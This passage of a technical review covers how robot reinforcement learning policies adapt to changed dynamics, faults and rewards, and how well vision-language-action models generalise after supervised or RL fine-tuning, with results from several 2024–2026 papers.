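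They also penalised the policy for entering situations where several versions of the model disagreed. In simulated tests on slippery ground, the success rate was 78% with no penalty, 94% with a moderate one and 60% with one ten times as large. A moderate penalty stopped the policy from exploiting the model's errors, but too large a penalty prevented it from adapting. The success rate also depended on the length of each practice run, falling from 94% with 100 predicted steps to 13% with 1,000, probably because prediction errors had more time to build up.

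In simulation, this method succeeded 97% of the time with the heavy load and 99% on slippery ground. A policy with fixed weights that inferred the conditions from its recent history succeeded 70% and 95% of the time. Another approach estimated the robot's added weight and the friction, then trained a new policy in a simulator with those settings. It worked almost as well with the load, at 96%, but always failed on slippery ground because it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

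Before adaptation, the real robot failed all five trials in each condition. Afterwards, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, but the improvement is large. The policy was fine-tuned inside the model, where its mistakes could not damage the robot. The risk to the hardware came from the half-hour of data collection.

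### Practising with faults

An agent can also fine-tune its policy directly in the changed environment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports a harder test that raised gravity to 13.5 and also changed friction and rewards. HiP3, whose performance drops were larger on changed tasks, had the best average result in this test among several recent fine-tuning methods.

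A robot with a weak motor has to command more torque than was recorded in its training data, but the behaviour-cloning term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) therefore dropped this term after offline training and fine-tuned with ordinary TD3.

They pre-trained policies on expert recordings from D4RL, then fine-tuned them for a million steps. In adversarial fine-tuning, the robot trains with the worst faults that a search finds for the pre-trained policy. They applied these faults half of the time for Hopper and a tenth of the time for the other two robots. For comparison, they fine-tuned other agents with random faults or no faults. The table shows normalised scores in tests without faults, with random faults and with the worst faults found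 by a new search.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 62.9 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 75.0 / 12.1 | 119.9 / 86.6 / −21.0 |
| From scratch, with the worst faults | 80.9 / 77.2 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 30.5 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 31.8 / 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 / 78.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 73.4 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 103.4 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned with random faults | 102.5 / 95.8 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 82.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 104.6 / 56.2 |
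| Fine-tuned with the worst faults | 84.3 / 89.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 73.8 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 99.6 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning in normal conditions raised Hopper's score under the worst faults only from 13.7 to 16.7, while fine-tuning with those faults raised it to 83.5. HalfCheetah and Ant gained more from fine-tuning in normal conditions, but they also did best under the worst faults after fine-tuning with them. Pre-training still helped, since agents that learned from scratch under the same kind of faults did worse on all three robots.

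The effect on performance in normal conditions differed between robots. Hopper's score without faults fell from 111.1 to 84.3, HalfCheetah's fell by about 7 points, and Ant's rose. Training with random faults was a better choice for everyday wear, since it gave the highest scores on all three robots in tests with random faults. Performance typically dropped at the start of fine-tuning but recovered quickly.

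Ayabe and colleagues then used an adaptive schedule that makes faults more frequent when the agent's recent scores improve and less frequent when they fall. After three million steps, the Hopper agent scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with the worst ones, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 under a schedule that steadily increased the faults. But after two million steps, the adaptive schedule's score without faults was only 75.0, so an engineer would need to choose carefully when to stop training.

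This training prepares a policy for a range of faults that an engineer can create in advance. Handling delayed commands or motors that reach their maximum force would require a different setup.

### When the reward changes

When the goal changes, the recorded transitions remain valid but their rewards become wrong. If the engineer knows the new reward function, the simplest remedy is to recalculate the reward for every transition, as Yarats and colleagues did with their exploratory data.

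Another option is to learn where each action leads separately from the reward. A successor representation, M(s, a, s′), is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after action a in state s. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward for being in s′. Suppose going left leads to two discounted visits to a kitchen, and going right leads to two visits to an office. If the reward of 1 moves from the kitchen to the office, the value of left falls from 2 to 0 and the value of right rises from 0 to 2. The agent can calculate both without relearning the building's layout.

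*Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent using successor representations with IQL in a four-room maze. Both learned the original task, but after the goal moved, IQL failed to learn correct values during fine-tuning, while the agent with successor representations adapted within a few steps. In a harder test with a four-legged robot, representations learned from varied datasets transferred better than those learned from expert or medium data. The future state visits that a successor representation predicts depend on the agent's policy, so the old representation may be a poor guide if the new goal requires very different behaviour.

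### What should offline training aim for?

If an agent will have to adapt after deployment, the most cautious policy that the recordings support may not be the best place to start. Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should then produce an "adaptive policy prior", a policy that can still improve. Such a policy needs a memory of what has happened since deployment, and it must sometimes try actions whose outcomes are uncertain and change its behaviour when they fail. It might adapt by updating its weights, by planning, or by responding to its recent history.

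Suppose a known action always gives a reward of 0.6. A second action, which does not appear in the recordings, is equally likely to be one that always gives 1 or one that always gives 0. The agent has ten tries. If it takes the known action every time, its total reward is 6.

If the agent tests the other action once, it can use whichever action is better for the remaining nine tries. Half the time the test gives a reward of 1, and the agent earns 10 in total. Otherwise the test gives 0, and the agent goes back to the known action and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7. With only one try, testing earns 0.5 on average and the known action earns 0.6, so the known action is better. With n tries, testing earns 0.8n − 0.3 on average, which is more than the known action's 0.6n when there are at least two tries.

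A policy without memory cannot use this strategy. It faces the same choice each time, so it can always take the known action and earn 6, always take the other and earn 5 on average, or mix them and earn something in between. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, proved that the best policy without memory can perform far worse than the best policy with memory.

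In one example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which door to use, but the agent may misread a picture it has never seen. If it does, a policy that depends only on the current state will keep pulling the same locked door, because the state hasn't changed, while a policy with memory can try another door.

Conservative methods handle this uncertainty by seeking a policy that does well even in the worst environment consistent with the recordings. In the example, testing could earn as little as 5.4, so they choose the certain 6. Bayesian offline RL instead gives each plausible environment a probability and seeks the highest average return, so it chooses testing, which averages 7.7. After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments in which that observation was more likely.

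The strongest argument for caution is that many agents do not get ten harmless tries. If a failed test breaks the robot and ends its work, testing earns 5 on average (half of 10 and half of 0). Even if the robot can continue, caution earns more on average when a failed test does more than 3.4 points of damage. A hospital may also prefer a certain 6 to a gamble that sometimes gives 5.4, even if the gamble has a higher average. The example also assumes known probabilities, but a real agent has to estimate them from recordings that may contain almost no information about the untried action.

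Defenders of pessimism also object on technical grounds. Pessimism exists largely to control overestimated values, and an agent that treats unfamiliar actions as promising may be following its critic's errors. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation returns when pessimism is relaxed. Defenders therefore argue that offline training should provide a reliable start and leave exploration to online methods. Ni and colleagues accept this when online experience is plentiful, but not when it is scarce, because an agent with a narrow policy may use up its few attempts on familiar actions.

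Some evidence suggests that an agent can do without explicit pessimism. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) first tested a choice between two actions over 100 tries. The recordings contained only one action, which gave a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always stayed with that action. The Bayesian agent briefly tested the other, losing a little reward when it was worse and gaining much more when it was better.

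The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory inside a group of world models and often predicts 64 to 512 steps ahead. Long predictions reduce the effect of an overestimated value at the end of the sequence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 5 adds about 4.75 after five steps, but only 0.67 after 200. NEUBAY stops a prediction when the models disagree too much, to limit the models' errors.

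Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading conservative methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. These results weaken the claim that offline RL always needs explicit pessimism, but they give no general reason to abandon pessimism when the data already contain good behaviour.

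The case for adaptive policies is less well tested in changed environments. A Bayesian agent considers environments that agree with its recordings but differ in what the recordings don't cover. In the maze with the moved wall, the true environment contradicts the recordings, so the agent may have given it almost no probability. To adapt quickly, the agent must also allow for the recordings being out of date.

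The two positions overlap in practice. Ni and colleagues accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary, and the two-legged robot did best with a moderate penalty for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues propose testing agents over several episodes in both unchanged and changed environments and adding up the returns, so that early failures count alongside later improvement. Few offline benchmarks measure whether a policy can improve across episodes.

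## Do large pre-trained robot policies generalise better?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it on robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, outputs actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 use flow policies that output several continuous actions at a time. Engineers adapt a pre-trained VLA model to their own robot and tasks by training it on more demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

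Researchers hope that a robot trained to pick up a green mug will also pick up a pink one, because its network learned what pink means from internet images and text before it controlled an arm. But those images and text contain no motor commands, so the robot still has to learn which movement suits which scene from demonstrations, which are expensive to collect and often repetitive. Pre-training may therefore help a robot recognise things missing from its demonstrations without teaching it the movements they require.

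### Changes of appearance and changes of action

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the demonstrated movement valid from changes that require a different one. A new tablecloth usually doesn't matter to a robot that repeats what it learned, but if someone swaps the bowl and the plate, the robot makes the same movement and picks up the wrong object.

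Two benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, make such changes to the simulated LIBERO tasks. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both. The table gives success rates in per cent for two conventionally trained models and for whichever of the nine did best on each change.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | VLA-Adapter | Best of nine |
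|---|---|---|---|
| Background texture | 95.7 | 90.7 | 99.6 |
| Lighting | 95.5 | 93.2 | 99.0 |
| Camera position | 94.7 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Sensor noise | 28.2 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| Object's appearance | 95.2 | 89.6 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 88.6 | 93.2 | 97.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 40.3 | 52.6 | 59.1 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 0.0 | 2.3 | 22.6 |

The best models handle changes in appearance almost perfectly, but some others do not. MolmoAct, for example, succeeded only 10% of the time when the camera moved. No model coped well with a new starting pose or swapped objects, both of which usually require the robot to move differently.

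Pre-training on more robot data helps some models handle swapped positions, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues tested the published LIBERO versions of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 on four groups of tasks. When positions were swapped, π0.5 succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time, depending on the group, and GR00T-N1.7 never exceeded 2.2%.

Most of the failures were fluent movements towards the wrong goal. In 381 trials designed to show what π0.5 does when the task changes, it followed a familiar behaviour 69% of the time and acted incoherently only 4% of the time. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. In nine trials they swapped the target with another object and then moved both slightly, and each time the arm tracked the object now in the target's old place. The policy used its camera to guide the movement, but not to identify which object the instruction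 referred to.

*Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in tests that recombined familiar elements, such as a known object and a destination that had never appeared together in training. Some tests also included objects the robot had never handled. Five VLA models succeeded on 86% to 98% of the original simulated tasks but 8.5% to 39% of the altered ones. On a physical robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at trained combinations but 15 of 100 attempts at new ones.

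To find out which ability had failed, Zhang and colleagues split the chance of success into two factors:

chance of reaching the right object × chance of success after reaching it

If a robot goes to the right object 20% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, its overall success rate is 18%, and perfect handling would raise this to only 20%. In simulation, starting the unchanged π0.5 policy with the gripper already in a suitable position beside the correct object raised its grasping success from 64.5% to 95.8%. The policy had therefore kept the skill but was often using it in the wrong place.

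Their method, ReGuide, makes this correction automatically, using object positions and typical approach poses from the demonstrations. It raised the success rate on new combinations from 15% to 90% on the physical robot without retraining the policy. However, it needs a separate system to locate the objects, and its rules for approaching, carrying and releasing them suit pick-and-place and pushing tasks better than tasks like folding a shirt.

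### Can fine-tuning erase what the model knew?

One explanation for these failures is that the model forgets what it learned in pre-training. Behaviour cloning trains a network only to reproduce actions, so fine-tuning on a green mug does nothing to preserve its knowledge of the colour pink. Dalal and colleagues tested how well a model answered questions about pictures during supervised fine-tuning, and it lost 94% of its original accuracy within 10,000 training steps.

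They then tested whether preventing this loss would help the robot generalise. Their method, Anchor-Align, trains the network to minimise

imitation error + λ₁ × anchoring error + λ₂ × alignment error

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. The anchoring error is the average squared difference between the network's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the original vision-language model. For the alignment error, a program labels each recorded movement with one of six words, such as "left" or "up", and the network has to predict that word from the same image and instruction. This connects the model's knowledge of language to its own movements.

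With Anchor-Align, the model kept about 65% of its original question-answering accuracy. The table compares its average success on the two benchmarks with that of versions that change one part of the method.

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model frozen | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Alignment only | 65.9 | 88.6 |
| Anchoring only | 68.1 | 87.3 |
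| Anchor-Align | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| Anchor-Align with the direction words shuffled | 61.4 | 84.9 |

Anchoring alone improved both scores, which supports the idea that forgetting causes some of the damage. But freezing the vision-language model, which prevents forgetting completely, gave the worst results. The original knowledge is useful only if training also connects it to action. Shuffling the words, so that "forward" might mean right, removed the whole gain even with the anchoring still in place.

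Forgetting also explains little of the failure on swapped objects. Anchor-Align raised success on them from 2.3% to only 22.6%, and the frozen model, which had forgotten nothing, never succeeded.

The physical tests used 20 attempts per condition. After training on a green mug, an ordinary model still picked up the green mug 90% of the time when asked for a pink one. The Anchor-Align model always picked up the pink mug but placed it correctly in only 40% of attempts. With familiar objects in new layouts, Anchor-Align raised success rates from 20–35% to 35–60%, depending on the task and the model.

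Some of Anchor-Align's gains appear even in the setting where the demonstrations took place. In that setting, a two-armed robot had to lift a plate of tomatoes onto a box, and its success at placing the plate rose from 5% to 100%. Anchor-Align therefore seems to improve how the model learns to move as well as how much it retains, so the overall improvement cannot be used to measure how much harm forgetting does.

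### What repeated demonstrations leave undecided

Chen and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the demonstrations. If "put the bowl on the plate" always accompanies roughly the same movement, a network can fit the data equally well by linking the sentence directly to the movement or by locating the bowl. More recordings of the same arrangement cannot favour the second solution, as in the red door example. In their tests, success on swapped objects and changed goals was still at least 34 points below success on the original tasks after they increased the LIBERO data from a quarter of the demonstrations to all of them.

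Their remedy is to pair each instruction with different scenes that require different movements. They tested this on a physical robot arm, training each model on 400 demonstrations. One model learned from a single layout and the others from four. The researchers then tested the models with objects in positions that none of them had seen.

| Training data | Trained positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
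| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 |
| Four layouts, with matching scenes trained together | 37/40 | 35/40 |

Since the number of demonstrations was the same, the improvement must come mainly from the variety of layouts. Most of the improvement appeared before the researchers changed the training procedure to process matching scenes together. In simulation, the full method raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects to 59%, from 36% for a model trained for equally long on the standard data.

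Varied training data helped the model follow instructions only about the features that varied. After training on scenes with varied destinations, the model wrongly put the bowl in the old place in 3 of 30 attempts when the instruction named a new destination, down from 29. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because every demonstration in that group of tasks had involved a bowl.

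The robot must also be able to see which movement a scene requires. In an early version, the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right instead, or also shifting the objects, made the scenes easier to tell apart and restored performance.

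Pre-training therefore mainly changes what the demonstrations need to cover. A VLA model needs fewer examples of different lighting or tablecloths, but it still needs demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different actions. Forgetting makes the problem worse, because a model that no longer links the word "pink" to the colour cannot use it to choose between two mugs.

### Supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning

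Trial and error can also supply varied experience. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task, either by imitation or with PPO. They then tested it in 15 unfamiliar settings that changed the scene's appearance, the instruction and the objects it refers to, or movement conditions such as the robot's starting pose.

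Average success in the unfamiliar settings was about 55% after supervised fine-tuning and 75% after RL. In familiar scenes, it was about 78% and 94%. Most of RL's 20-point lead in unfamiliar settings therefore comes from a policy that is better in both, since the drop in success from familiar to unfamiliar settings shrank only from 23 points to 19.

RL's lead also depends on how well the supervised model is trained. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the experiment and got similar results for RL. But its supervised model reached 62% in unfamiliar settings with only 2,000 demonstrations and 7,500 training steps, compared with 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 steps in the original. Long training on a narrow task may have hurt the original model, much as pass@k fell in late checkpoints of other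 robot policies. However, the two models also differed in their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training time.

The reproduction also tested ways of combining imitation with RL. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | Familiar scenes | New appearance | New instruction | New execution | Average, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 | 62 |
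| RL, 2 million steps | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| RL, 1 million steps | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| RL from the supervised model, 1 million steps | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 | 69 |
| RL with a penalty for leaving the supervised policy, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 77 |

RL outperforms supervised fine-tuning by 36 points on execution, 15 on instructions and only 2 on appearance. This fits the earlier evidence that offline agents often choose bad actions in states they reach by themselves, because an RL agent trains in those states.

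Continuing directly from the supervised model worked poorly for execution. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the model had fitted the demonstrations too closely to change easily. Starting from a less specialised version of OpenVLA worked better, with a penalty for differing from the supervised policy. As in ANCHOR, the penalty faded to zero, here after 300,000 steps. This method matched the average result of the longer RL run in half the steps.

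The strength of the penalty matters, though the evidence is noisy. With a sixth of the best weight, success in unfamiliar settings was 52%, worse than with no penalty. There is no obvious reason why a weak pull towards a decent policy would do harm, and each configuration had only one or two training runs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

Even the shorter run took 12,500 simulated episodes of 80 steps each, which would be a lot of practice for a physical robot. RL also does not automatically teach a robot to choose between objects. When Chen and colleagues applied standard RL after supervised fine-tuning, models trained on the more varied scenes kept much of their advantage.

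### Success on physical robots

A simulator can supply thousands of attempts, but what a policy learns there may fail on a real robot. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines simulated training with real demonstrations. Its method, RL-Co, first fine-tunes the policy with supervised learning on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The policy then trains with RL in the simulator while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. Without that continued imitation, real-world success fell substantially.

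They tested the policies on a physical arm that had to pick up and place objects, push a cube, and open and close a drawer. These are average success rates over the four tasks, in per cent.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| RL-Co | 64.0 | 66.1 |

On the pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time with RL-Co but only 6% when it had trained entirely in the simulator. Adding visual variety to the real demonstrations was less effective than RL-Co. When the researchers used a video model to create 1,000 altered versions of them, success was 67%, compared with 72% from the original demonstrations alone. Performance also fell least with RL-Co when objects and starting poses were unfamiliar, though the researchers tested this on only one task. Each result comes from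 a single trained model. Even with RL-Co, π0.5 pushed the correct cube only 18% of the time.

RL directly on a physical robot can be quick if a person helps. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg, potting a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. Where necessary, they first trained the model on demonstrations until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time. A small second network then learned corrections to the model's actions, and a critic chose between the original and corrected actions. A human operator could take over when the robot went wrong.

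After an average of 19 minutes of online data per task, the robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task. Supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 20.5 successes out of 30. On four of the tasks, an RL system that started without a pre-trained VLA model averaged 5.5 out of 30 with the same amount of practice, but it also used a different algorithm. A policy that fails 10% of the time would still succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so these results don't prove that the robot never fails.

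The large model in EXPO-FT keeps imitating data that include its own experience, a practice that ruined the smaller flow policies in *Freeze, Don't Clone*. It may have avoided this because the demonstrations stayed in its data, and because the human operator and the correcting network kept adding actions it would not have proposed. The operator intervened most often at the beginning, when an initial drop would be most likely, so the training results do not show how far the policy's performance would have fallen on its own.

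Dong and colleagues varied the starting positions in their tests but kept the tasks the same. Their perfect scores show that a large pre-trained policy can become very reliable at a task it was trained on, but not that it could handle a new combination of object and destination. The π0.5 policy that Zhang and colleagues tested usually failed on such combinations.
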